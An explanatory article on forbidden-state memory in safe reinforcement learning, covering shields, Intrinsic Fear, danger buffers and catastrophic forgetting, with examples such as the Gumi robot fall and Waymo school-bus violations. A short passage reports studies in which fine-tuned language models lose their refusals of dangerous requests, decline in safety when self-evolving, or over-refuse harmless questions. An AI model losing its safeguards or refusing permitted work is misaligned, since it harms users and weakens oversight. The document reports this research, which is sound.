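# Forbidden-state memory: how agents remember unsafe states and avoid returning to them

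## Agents, unsafe states and learning by trial

A forbidden-state memory is a lasting record of states or actions judged unsafe, which an agent consults to restrict its later choices. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying actions and observing the results. Some of those results are accidents, and the memory is meant to keep the agent from repeating them.

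On 20 June 2024 a delivery robot fell down a staircase at the city council building in Gumi, South Korea. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Silently Working Then Suddenly Rushing Down Stairs*, it was carrying administrative documents across the second floor when it spun on the spot, rushed towards the stairs, dropped about two metres and stopped working. City staff were monitoring it remotely. The cause was still unknown six days later, when The Star's *South Korea administrative robot defunct after apparent suicide* (2024) reported that the company would analyse the pieces.

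Suppose a replacement robot takes over the same round and needs a stored entry to keep it from falling in the same place. Storing only the place ("top of the second-floor stairs") would work poorly, because the robot may have to pass the stairs on every delivery and standing near them does no harm. Storing only the movement ("drive forward") would be worse, because the robot does little else. A useful entry would combine the two and rule out driving forward from that spot while facing that way. But if the spinning came from a failed sensor, the first robot was a danger near any staircase, and an entry about this one would protect very little.

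### The robot's problem as a decision process

In reinforcement learning, the robot is the agent and the building around it is the environment. A state describes the situation at one moment, here the robot's position on a floor grid, its heading and perhaps its battery charge. An action is a move the robot can make in that state. Actions do not always have the intended result, so each combination of state and action has transition probabilities, the chances of ending up in each possible next state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a grid robot that, on the command "right", moves right with probability 0.8 and slips up or down with probability 0.1 each.

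After every action, the agent receives a reward, a number that rates the immediate result. In Bista's grid, the robot gets 10 for reaching its goal, loses 1 for each step and loses 5 for hitting a wall. An episode is one run from start to finish. For the Gumi robot, an episode would start when it picks up a document and end when it delivers the document or falls. The agent picks its actions using a rule called its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

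Together these parts make up a Markov decision process (MDP), which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write as

$$M = (S, A, P, r, \gamma),$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ the transition probability, $r(s, a)$ the reward and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the average over many runs of the discounted rewards added up:

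$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid \pi \,\right].$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the first action, $r_1$ the reward for the second, and so on. If an episode ends, the sum stops there.

The Markov assumption, that the current state and action predict what comes next as well as the whole history would, matters for a memory of accidents. Bista's counterexample is a robot that sees only its current camera image. The robot can see identical images while moving at different speeds, and the same action then leads to different places. A robot that stored such an image as "unsafe" could not distinguish a slow approach from a full-speed one, so it would have to block both or neither.

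Maximizing expected return can favor a route that risks a fall. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for a delivery and loses 1 for each move, with no discounting. The short route takes four moves, and the second runs along the edge of the stairs, where the robot has a 0.1 probability of falling, which ends the episode. This route returns 6 if the robot succeeds and −2 if it falls, an average of 5.2. A detour that avoids the edge takes eight moves and returns 2. The short route therefore has the higher expected return, even though the robot falls down the stairs in a tenth of its runs.

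A penalty for falling makes the detour the better route only if the designer sets it above 32. At 20, the short route still averages 3.2 per delivery, compared with 2 for the detour. After one fall, a memory entry forbidding the second move would make the robot take the detour whatever the penalty. Under the original rewards, the robot would then collect 2 per delivery instead of 5.2.

### Why exploration leads to harm

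The calculation treated the probabilities as known. A learning agent usually starts without them and learns them by acting, so it must sometimes try actions other than the one that looks best. In reinforcement learning, this is called exploration, and using what the agent has already learned is called exploitation. The simplest method is "epsilon-greedy" choice, in which the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the best action it knows.

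Put a robot with four possible moves at the top of the stairs and set ε to 0.1. A tenth of its choices are random and a quarter of those point over the edge, so chance alone sends it down on one visit in forty. Over a hundred visits the probability of at least one fall is about 92%. The random moves also take no account of what the robot has learned. They go on at the same rate after the first fall, even when its own estimates rank that move as the worst available. (Agents built on neural networks have a further problem, since training on new experience can erase what they learned from rare accidents.)

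In a simulator, all this takes only computing time. Outside one, as Bista points out, a drone cannot crash thousands of times and a medical system cannot try dangerous treatments at random. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning also assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that this assumption fails in many real applications, because an agent cannot recover by itself from a catastrophic action. The Gumi robot, for example, could not have used a memory of its own fall. Such a record helps only if it outlasts the machine and reaches a replacement, a repaired copy or the rest of a fleet.

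Exploring carefully does not solve the problem if the agent has no idea where the danger lies. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, study agents that do not know in advance which actions, in which states, cause a catastrophe, meaning an outcome the agent should never cause. They conclude that such agents are sure to make mistakes while learning a useful policy. A forbidden pair is a state together with an action that the agent must not take in it. If designers could list these pairs beforehand, they would remove them from the problem.

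### Three aims

A "safe" learning agent can mean one that never has an accident, one that never has the same accident twice, or one that rarely has accidents. Wachi and colleagues review seven common ways of writing a safety constraint into the problem, and none is defined in terms of repetition. These constraints limit harm over a whole run or at each step, on average, in probability or with certainty.

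The strictest requirement is that the agent never has an accident. According to *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), this means that every policy the agent uses while learning must be safe, as well as the final one. Some hazards require this standard, such as the torque limits of robot arms, which Kushwaha and colleagues mention because exceeding them even once can permanently damage the hardware. But an agent can meet the standard only if it starts with some knowledge of what is safe. The method in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), for instance, keeps the agent inside a region already certified as safe and enlarges that region from within. For the delivery robot, the prior knowledge might be a floor plan with the stairs marked.

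Keeping the accident rate low is a much weaker requirement than never repeating an accident. The designer sets a budget for expected harm, and the agent earns as much reward as it can within that budget. Many operators would accept a limit of one fall per thousand deliveries, but a delivery robot could meet it and still fall down the same staircase every time. Shperberg and colleagues argue that under budget methods in general, agents either repeat their mistakes or face a limit so tight that they avoid mistakes by achieving very little, for example by not moving.

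Shperberg and colleagues aim for agents that never repeat an accident, like a toddler who touches a hot stove only once. In their engineering example, one car rear-ends another, and they would like neither that car nor any other to do it again. Measuring progress towards this aim requires counting first and repeat violations separately. A first violation is an entry into an unsafe state that the memory does not yet contain, and a repeat violation is an entry into one that it already contains.

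The school-bus record of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, shows that cars can have a low accident rate and still repeat the same mistake. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the company cites twelve times fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human benchmarks. But the Austin school district had recorded 24 violations by Waymo cars at stopped school buses since the start of the school year, several of them after a software update meant to fix the problem. About 98% of the people the district cited once in the first semester did not get a second citation. The comparison is a little unfair, since Waymo answers for a whole fleet and most people answer for one car, but a fleet with common software is close to being a single driver.

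In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after the company declared the fix complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. If so, the repeats stopped, but only after some months and at least two attempts at a fix.

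By itself, a forbidden-state memory is meant to prevent repeat accidents. It starts out empty, so it cannot prevent the first fall unless someone fills it from another source. Its effect on the accident rate depends on the environment. In a building with 50 forbidden pairs, a perfect memory allows at most 50 accidents, so the number of accidents per delivery falls towards zero as the robots make more deliveries. Fifty accidents would still break many robots, and there is no such limit where new hazards keep appearing.

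### From accident to restriction

Any such memory requires six steps: detect the harm, decide what to forbid, store the entry, match it to new situations, restrict the agent's choice, and revise the entry. Two accidents in Chicago show most of these steps at human speed, with company staff doing what a learning agent would have to do itself. On 22 March 2026 a Serve Robotics delivery robot drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter, and two days later a Coco Robotics machine went through another. The details come from *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), an article on the website of GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania.

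Software can recognise a catastrophe by a strongly negative reward or by a fixed criterion such as "any collision", but both signals may arrive only after the damage is done. In the Serve robot's case, the damage was easy to detect once there was glass all over the pavement, but all three of the robot's internal sensors had failed at once beforehand.

Deciding what to forbid is harder, and the companies drew different lessons from similar crashes. Serve changed its software so that robots slow down around bus shelters. Coco found that a remote operator had chosen to go through the shelter to get around a post, and told its operators never to drive through one, even when the way looks clear. Neither company banned its robots from bus stops. An agent that forbids the last action it took before an accident will often forbid the wrong one. A robot already tipping over the top step made its mistake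 earlier and is now in a dead end, a state from which it can no longer avoid the catastrophe. Shperberg and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent receives a correct safety label for every action it takes.

The memory can be a simple table of forbidden pairs. One advantage of a table is that operators can copy it. In the scheme of Shperberg and colleagues, a mistake by one agent goes into a record that every agent in the group must follow. By contrast, a record kept inside Serve would not have helped Coco two days later.

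The agent then has to recognise when an entry applies. Looking up the exact state works on a grid, where the robot returns to the same cells repeatedly. With continuous positions and speeds, the chance of meeting the same state twice is effectively zero, as Shperberg and colleagues acknowledge, so the entry must extend to similar states. Serve's rule, for example, covers every bus shelter, including those its robots have never hit. Extending an entry too far causes false blocks, in which the agent refuses safe actions, but if the entry is too narrow, the agent can repeat the accident in a slightly different position.

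Designs also differ in how a match affects the agent's choice. A shield, a component that checks each proposed action, can block a forbidden action or replace it. Softer designs subtract a penalty from the reward or only show the agent a reminder. Reminders don't always prevent repeated mistakes. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) studied language-model agents that write themselves lessons after failed tasks. With the lessons, 76.9% of repaired mistakes stayed repaired at a second encounter and 67.3% at a third, compared with 52.4% and 42.9% without them.

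A simple ban is hard to revise. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) observes that an agent that follows a prohibition never violates it but also can't learn that it was wrong, because once the agent stops taking an action, it gathers no more evidence about it. The correction has to come from outside the agent. According to a 2026 NHTSA recall notice, after Waymo's software was found to be prone to entering closed construction zones on freeways, the company restricted freeway driving altogether while it worked on a narrower safeguard, an update to detect and avoid those zones.

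An automatic rule can prune stored lessons, though crudely. *MetaAct* (2026) describes a system of action constraints for language-model agents that retires a lesson once the agent has used it three times with a success rate below one half. The rule doesn't distinguish failures caused by a bad lesson from failures caused by a hard task, so on WebShop, a simulated shopping task where the agent succeeded only 22% of the time, nearly every lesson was retired after its third use.

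## Why learning agents repeat mistakes, and how a separate danger buffer helps

The simplest way to record an accident is to give the agent a large negative reward. If the agent keeps its estimates of each action's value in a table, it needs no separate memory, because learning includes the penalty in those estimates and the harmful action ranks last from then on. In a neural network, however, the effect of the penalty can fade, and the agent may have to repeat the accident to learn about it again.

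### How a penalty fades

Q-learning, a standard method, estimates a number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action: the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and chooses well afterwards. After each move the algorithm shifts the estimate part of the way towards a target $y$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,y - Q(s,a)\,], \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

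Here $s'$ is the next state, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. If the move ends the episode, the target is the reward $r$.

A table has one cell for each state-action pair, and an update changes only the cell for the pair the agent has just tried. Suppose the delivery robot drives off the top step once, receives −100 and, with a learning rate of 0.5, lowers its estimate for that move from 0 to −50. The estimate stays at −50 unless the robot makes that move again, even after a million more deliveries.

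Tables become impractical when the states are camera images or continuous positions, so agents use a network instead. The network computes all its estimates from shared weights, so training on one state also changes the estimates for others. In a model with two weights, for example, the value of driving forward might be $w_1$ in the corridor and $w_1 + w_2$ at the stairs, with both weights starting at 0. The robot falls and receives −20, and training splits the correction evenly, so both weights become −10. The robot then spends weeks in the corridor, where driving forward is worth 12. Training raises $w_1$ to 12 and leaves $w_2$ at −10. The estimate at the stairs has now risen from −20 to 12 − 10 = 2, although the robot has had no new experience there.

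If the fall had stayed among the training examples, $w_2$ would have settled at −32 and both estimates would be right. So the model has room for the lesson, but the example has gone missing. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) demonstrates the same thing with a real network in a grid of two rooms, where the best moves in one room are the opposite of those in the other. The longer the network trains in the second room, the more it overwrites its values for the first. Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting. ("Catastrophic" describes the loss of learning, which may or may not concern an accident.)

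The replay buffer partly protects deep Q-networks (DQNs), which use a neural network for Q-learning, from repeating mistakes. It stores past experience, from which the algorithm draws random batches for training. But the buffer has a limited size, and a good policy fills it with safe driving. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) point out in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that the penalty stops working once newer experience has pushed the accidents out. A buffer that holds a million steps loses each accident after a million more steps.

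An agent that keeps all its past experience can still rarely train on its failures. If it has fallen 20 times in ten million steps and trains on random batches of 32, a fall appears in about one batch in 15,600. Falls also become rarer in the data as the policy improves.

A network can change a great deal over that many updates. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often the top-ranked action changes in agents that play Atari video games. In a typical DQN run, a single update changed it in about 10% of states. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, the figure was still about 5%. More than 50 practitioners had guessed how many updates a 10% change would take, and their median guess was 1,000. When Schaul and colleagues solved small problems with tables and classical dynamic programming, the top action changed only about once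 per state over the whole run.

These figures probably overstate how quickly an agent returns to a heavily penalised action, since switching is most common between actions with similar estimates. Even so, turning off random exploration won't keep an agent's behaviour fixed. Many of the Atari agents explored well enough with ε set to zero because their preferences kept shifting.

Designers also can't just aim for a network that forgets nothing. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) found forgetting in every deep-learning setting they tested, even when the data stayed the same throughout. They prove that exact Bayesian updating avoids forgetting, but the networks they trained learned most efficiently with a moderate amount of it. That is a reason to keep the record of accidents outside the weights that learn the task.

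### The forgetting test in Pong

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) directly tested whether forgetting causes repeat accidents. They counted it as a catastrophe when the agent's paddle in the video game Pong went close to the bottom of the screen. This is harmless in ordinary Pong, and an agent can always avoid it by moving up in time. A human overseer, and later a classifier trained on the overseer's decisions, blocked every attempt to move there.

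For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained an agent whose catastrophic actions were penalised but no longer blocked after the initial period of oversight. The penalty for each catastrophe was larger than the best score the agent could reach in a whole episode, so causing one was never worthwhile. The agent learned to avoid most catastrophes, but the rate levelled off above zero. The same happened in the two other games, Space Invaders and Road Runner.

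There were two possible explanations for the repeated mistakes. The agent drew its actions at random from its policy, so it might occasionally pick a bad one by chance, or continued training might make it forget what it had learned. To separate them, Saunders and colleagues took the blocked agent after it had mastered Pong and counted the catastrophes it attempted with and without random draws, and with learning switched on and off.

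| How the agent picks an action | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from its policy | 0.0001 | 12 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.0001 | 79 |
| Random draw from its policy | 0 | 3 |
| Always the most probable action | 0 | 0 |

Removing the random draws while the agent was still learning raised the catastrophe rate, probably because an agent that always takes its top choice repeats a bad one every time. The rate fell only when Saunders and colleagues set the learning rate to zero. They also found that the probability the learning agent gave to the catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten long after it had mastered the game.

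The agent used A3C, an algorithm that trains on its newest experience and keeps no replay buffer, so there was no buffer to enlarge. It forgot even though it received the penalty for every blocked attempt. The test covers only one game and one very simple catastrophe, though a simple lesson should be easier to retain. Freezing the network would prevent forgetting, but it only suits an agent that has nothing left to learn.

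### Intrinsic Fear, step by step

In 2016, Lipton and colleagues proposed a remedy called Intrinsic Fear. It stores evidence of accidents separately from all other experience and trains a second network on that evidence. The designer only has to supply a test that recognises a catastrophe once it has happened.

The designer first chooses a fear radius $k_r$, measured in steps. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the algorithm copies the last $k_r$ states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states into a safe buffer. If the delivery robot falls after 40 moves and the radius is five, the last five states before the fall go into the danger buffer and the rest into the safe buffer. If the episode was shorter than the radius, every state goes into the danger buffer. A state enters the danger buffer because a fall came soon after it, whether or not the robot did anything wrong there.

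The danger buffer never discards a state. This takes little memory as long as catastrophes are rare. With a radius of five, 20 falls produce only 100 entries.

After every move, the algorithm trains the second network, called the fear model, to tell states in the two buffers apart. Half of each batch comes from the danger buffer, labeled 1, and half from the safe buffer, labeled 0. A batch of 32 therefore always contains 16 danger states, however long ago the last fall was. In the earlier example, a fall appeared once in 15,600 batches of ordinary replay.

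Lipton and colleagues treat the fear model's output $F(s)$ as the probability that a catastrophe will follow within $k_r$ steps. Training on equal numbers of danger and safe states inflates this probability. Suppose there are 100 danger states among ten million, and a new state looks equally typical of both buffers. The model should give it 0.5, although only one in 100,000 such states comes shortly before a catastrophe. $F$ may still be acceptable as a warning signal, but not as an estimate of the accident rate.

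The warning then enters the learning target of the main network. Leaving out discounting, as Lipton and colleagues do in their formula, the new target is

$$y^{\text{IF}} = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s'),$$

where the fear factor $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the move ends in a catastrophe, the target is $r - \lambda$. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ gradually from zero, because large values otherwise made training unstable.

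An ordinary penalty is part of an old experience and disappears with it, whereas Intrinsic Fear computes the term $\lambda F(s')$ afresh at every update, for the state the agent has just reached. If the robot's policy drifts back towards the stairs, the penalty applies while the robot is still a few steps away, so a near miss can correct the policy, which previously took another fall. The penalty discourages the robot from going to the stairs but does not prevent it.

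### Results on toy problems and Atari games

Lipton and colleagues built a toy problem, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate this forgetting. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 each turn, plus some random noise. The reward each turn equals the position, but a player who goes past either end falls off. A simple solution is to go right below some threshold and left above it. A DQN quickly found a good policy, but with further training it ended up always moving right. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent stopped falling within 14 runs.

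In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Plain DQNs ended up failing at a constant rate. Intrinsic Fear did far better, but only once the fear radius was large enough. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failing runs, the fear model reacted only in the last five moves before the pole fell, when it was too late to correct anything. In the better runs, the model often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, which suggests it also detected mild danger. Lipton and colleagues settled on a radius of 20.

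The evidence for a lasting memory is weaker on three Atari games, where every lost life counted as a catastrophe. Agents with Intrinsic Fear earned more reward than plain DQNs in all three games and also lost fewer lives in Asteroids. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, a plain DQN never scored within the few thousand episodes allowed, while the agent with Intrinsic Fear learned to cross. This large gain mainly shows that the extra signal speeds up learning, because the plain DQN never learned to cross and so could not have forgotten how.

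In Seaquest, a diving game, agents with Intrinsic Fear scored much higher than agents without it but lost lives at about the same rate. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agents were trading lives for points. This is plausible because the fear factor was 0.5 and the radius was 5, so five steps of certain danger carried a total penalty of 2.5 units of reward. Seaquest is the most worrying of these results for a designer who wants no repeat accidents.

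Lipton and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, replaying catastrophes to the DQN more often than random sampling would, but it did not improve on the plain DQN. They concluded that the agent needs the wider danger zone as well as the memory of the accident, though they give no figures for the comparison.

### How much reward the fear can cost

A penalty on danger states could make the agent too timid, so Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the fear model is perfect, and that the best policy for the original problem is in the danger zone with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Write $\eta$ for the average reward per step, $\pi^*$ for that best policy and $\tilde\pi$ for the best policy under the penalty. Then

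$$\eta(\pi^*) - \eta(\tilde\pi) \le \lambda\varepsilon.$$

The result holds because the penalty lowers the score of $\pi^*$ by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$, $\tilde\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ on the penalised problem, and removing the penalty can only raise the score of $\tilde\pi$.

With $\lambda = 40$, as in Adventure Seeker, and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the agent gives up at most 0.04 reward per step. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the limit of 2 is uninformative because the average reward can't exceed 1. At this fear factor, the theorem is useful only if the best policy spends less than 2.5% of its time in the danger zone. Adventure Seeker may not meet that condition, because its reward keeps rising right up to the edge.

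A second theorem shows that when the fear model is learned from limited data, the extra loss shrinks as the number of labelled states grows. Because the proof contains a constant of 3,200, with $\lambda = 40$ and no change to the discount factor, the theorem guarantees nothing until there are at least 128,000 labelled states for each unit of VC dimension, a measure of how complex the fear model is. Both theorems limit lost reward but not the number of accidents.

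### Split buffers after Intrinsic Fear

Later work kept the separate buffer but used its contents differently. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained simulated pucks, arms and four-legged robots to reach targets without touching barriers. With a standard algorithm called STEVE, the agent kept having catastrophes after it had learned the task, much as in Pong. Xu and colleagues split the replay buffer into a safe and an unsafe part and drew equal numbers of examples from each.

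They then corrected for the imbalance with importance sampling, which gives the over-represented unsafe examples less weight. If the correction is complete, the unsafe examples count for no more on average than they would in a single buffer with the same contents. The separate buffer still ensures that every batch includes unsafe examples and that examples of safe driving can't push them out of memory.

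Xu and colleagues credit the split buffer for the much lower number of catastrophes in one of their comparison agents. But that agent also had a component that blocked dangerous actions, and no experiment tested one without the other. Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophes more often, without success, so the evidence for oversampling alone is rather weak.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) use the buffer much as Intrinsic Fear did, to train a separate warning model. They store a simulated four-legged robot's safe and unsafe experience separately and sample the two at a fixed ratio that the designer can set. They give the familiar reason that the robot falls less often as it improves, so a model trained on a single buffer would forget earlier failures.

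The warning model predicts whether the robot will stay up over a fixed number of steps, which serves as the fear radius. Ju and colleagues give less weight to states further from the fall, whereas Intrinsic Fear labels every state within the radius 1. Looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked better overall than looking less far or further ahead. At 50 steps the model tended to become overcautious on unfamiliar ground, and the robot sometimes fell more often. The complete system withstood shoves and faulty motor commands better than two alternatives, but Ju and colleagues did not test it without the separate buffers.

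### Forgotten constraints in 2025 and 2026

Intrinsic Fear dates from a time when a DQN playing Atari was a standard test, so its results may not show whether newer methods still forget. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) looked for forgetting in agents whose task changes during training. In one test, a simulated robot arm closes a tap, pushes a button and shuts a drawer, then repeats the sequence. Throughout, it must avoid tipping over a coffee mug that stands in the way.

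One of the agents used constrained policy optimization (CPO), a method that limits expected harm. Its violations jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. They jumped again when the button task returned. Inexperience may partly explain the first jump, since the new task moved the arm past the mug in a different way. It explains the second less well, because the agent had already practised the button task with the mug in place.

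Coursey and colleagues avoided the jumps with a method called Safe EWC. It subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward and uses elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to the weights that mattered most in earlier tasks. But the arm completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% under CPO. Because it seldom got as far as the button, it had few chances to knock over the mug, so the low number of violations is poor evidence of memory. Safe EWC did better with a simulated running robot that had to obey a speed limit while losing and regaining its legs. It had fewer violations than CPO and slightly more reward on that task, though results varied widely between runs.

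Some other constrained agents forgot much less than CPO did, but they hardly ever succeeded on the mug tasks. General experience replay earned the least reward on the running robot and ran out of memory on the other two benchmarks. Coursey and colleagues recommend methods that retain safety constraints explicitly, for instance by rehearsing safety-critical states from a buffer. They did not test this rehearsal, which is close to what Intrinsic Fear did.

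Language models show a similar loss when developers train them further. According to *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), even harmless new training data can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a steady decline in safety as models train on data they generated themselves. Mixing safety examples into the new data is the counterpart of a danger buffer, and the proportion matters here too. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), too many such examples led models to refuse harmless questions.

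*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) takes a stricter approach than replay or EWC. It starts from a complete labelling of forbidden pairs and computes a range for every weight in the network. Any policy whose weights are within these ranges provably picks a safe action wherever an unsafe one exists. After each training step on a new task, the algorithm moves any weight that has left its range back into it. In two small grid worlds, this preserved safe behaviour on the original task, while ordinary retraining and EWC could both lose it. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the labels and applies to an agent that always takes its top-ranked action.

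Anisimov and colleagues also warn that a shield may hide forgetting instead of preventing it. For example, Saunders and colleagues' Pong agent caused no catastrophes with the blocker in place, but it still attempted one about every 83 episodes.

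## Storing forbidden actions in a table and blocking them

A neural network can gradually lose what it learned from an accident, but a table entry stays the same until someone changes it. Shperberg and colleagues use such a table in ShieldPPO, the simplest exact form of forbidden-state memory. When an action proves catastrophic, the agent records the state and the action in the table. Before each later move, it looks up its current state and excludes any action listed there. The agent learns its policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy network in small steps and uses only the newest experience.

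### The shield formula

Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the table of forbidden pairs found so far. The shield is a function that returns 0 for a pair in the table and 1 for any other pair:

$$\sigma(s,a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } (s,a) \in \mathcal{T},\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For any one state, these values form the action mask. The agent then follows the shielded policy

$$\pi^{\sigma}(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi(a \mid s)\,\sigma(s,a)}{Z(s)} & \text{if at least one action is allowed in } s,\\[2mm] \pi_{\text{default}}(a \mid s) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

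where $Z(s) = \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\,\sigma(s,a')$ is the total probability of the allowed actions. Dividing by $Z(s)$ makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again.

Suppose the delivery robot is at the top of the stairs, and its policy gives probability 0.4 to driving forward, 0.3 to turning left, 0.2 to turning right and 0.1 to reversing. It drives forward and falls, and a repaired copy returns to the same state with that action now in the table. Driving forward now has probability 0. The other three probabilities sum to $Z = 0.6$, and dividing by $Z$ raises them to 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. Turning left is still one and a half times as likely as turning right. The ban also covers exploratory moves.

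The default policy takes over when the table rules out every action in a state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article, suggests a preset action such as braking or landing, or else the least dangerous action available. Unless the robot has an emergency action outside the table, the default policy can only choose an action that has already caused a catastrophe in that state.

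Most shields in the literature avoid leaving the agent with no allowed action because engineers compute them beforehand from a model of the environment. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines a safe action as one that leads only to states where another safe action exists, so an agent that starts in a safe state always has a safe action available. A table built from past accidents doesn't guarantee this, so it can let a robot move onto a narrow ledge where every action is blocked.

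### What the table guarantees

The agent never repeats a listed action in the same state as long as one allowed action remains. For this guarantee to be useful, Shperberg and colleagues assume that the environment has discrete states, the forbidden pairs fit in memory, and the agent receives a correct label for the action that caused the catastrophe. If the label is wrong, the agent still avoids the listed pair, but the accident can happen again.

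The guarantee covers individual state-action pairs, so the robot can still have the same kind of accident more than once. If the edge of the stairs spans five cells of the floor grid, the robot can fall once from each. If its state also includes battery charge in ten levels, there are 50 forbidden pairs and up to 50 falls, because the table records a fall at 80% charge separately from one at 70%. Designers can reduce this number by leaving details that don't affect safety out of the stored state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends the same pruning for the models that ordinary shields use.

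If its labels are correct, a table never blocks a safe action. It can also be reused across tasks, because the stairs are as dangerous on the way to the post room as on the way to the mayor's office. A penalty learned by a network mixes the danger with the value of the current task, so it transfers less well to other tasks. Before releasing a new policy, operators can check what it would do in each state listed in the table.

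### Keeping the table small

Storage is hardly a problem for a real robot fleet. At 16 bytes per state-action pair, even a table recording 100,000 accidents takes up only 1.6 megabytes. The table can become too large when simulated agents make millions of mistakes or when each state takes a lot of space to describe.

Shperberg and colleagues suggest deleting entries that the agent rarely meets, such as the least recently used ones, because many early mistakes happen in places that a better policy no longer visits. Some events are also very unlikely to recur. Their example is a Waymo car's encounter with an elderly woman in a wheelchair who was chasing a duck.

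But deleting entries gives up the guarantee, first for rare hazards because their entries are used least. An entry may also go unused because the policy has learned to avoid that state. If the network later forgets to avoid it, the entry that would have blocked the mistake is gone. An operator who counts violations against the current table would then record a repeat violation as a first one.

A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970, saves space without forgetting any entry. It consists of $m$ bits, all starting at 0, and $k$ hash functions, each of which turns a pair into a position among the bits. To store a pair, the program sets its $k$ bits to 1. To look up a pair, it checks the same $k$ bits and reports a match if all of them are 1. A stored pair always matches because its bits never return to 0. But other entries may happen to have set all the bits of a safe pair, and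 then the filter reports a match for that pair too. After $n$ entries, the probability of this is approximately

$$p \approx \left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^{k}.$$

With 100,000 entries, a million bits (125 kilobytes) and seven hash functions, $p$ is about 0.8%. A delivery can involve hundreds of moves, and on a route of 200 different safe moves, the chance that the filter blocks at least one is about 81%. The filter gives the same answer for the same pair every time, so the robot would need a detour on every affected route for as long as the filter is in use.

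Using sixteen bits per entry and eleven hash functions lowers the false-positive rate $p$ to about 0.05% and the chance of a false block on the route to about 9%. The designer also has to guess the final number of entries. If the smaller filter ends up with 200,000 entries, its false-positive rate rises from 0.8% to about 14%. Operators cannot delete a wrong entry from a standard Bloom filter, because clearing its bits could erase other entries that share them. A plain table is usually worth the extra space when the memory needs corrections.

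### LavaGrid

Shperberg and colleagues tested ShieldPPO in LavaGrid, a small grid world they designed. The agent walks from a start to a goal, and the walls never move. In about 94% of episodes, the floor is safe. In the rest, lava covers one or more tiles, most often along the best route, and stepping on it ends the episode. The lava comes in three types, with frequencies of 94%, 5% and 1%. There are about $2 \times 10^{25}$ possible layouts, of which a few are common and almost all will never occur.

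The agent observes the nearby tiles in front of it, the relative position of the goal and a code for the current layout, but not the lava. Shperberg and colleagues chose this design to prevent generalisation. Lava on one tile might represent a dog running in front of a car and lava on the next tile a patch of ice, so what the agent learns about one shouldn't apply to the other. The rarest layouts share a single code, so if the table uses the agent's observations as its states, an entry made in one of them also applies in the others, where the same move may be safe.

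The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, −1,000 for stepping into lava, and small rewards along the way that depend on its distance to the goal. Shperberg and colleagues compared ShieldPPO with ordinary PPO and three existing safety methods. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both limit expected harm. Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and they ran it at a cautious and a bolder setting. All results are averages over five runs.

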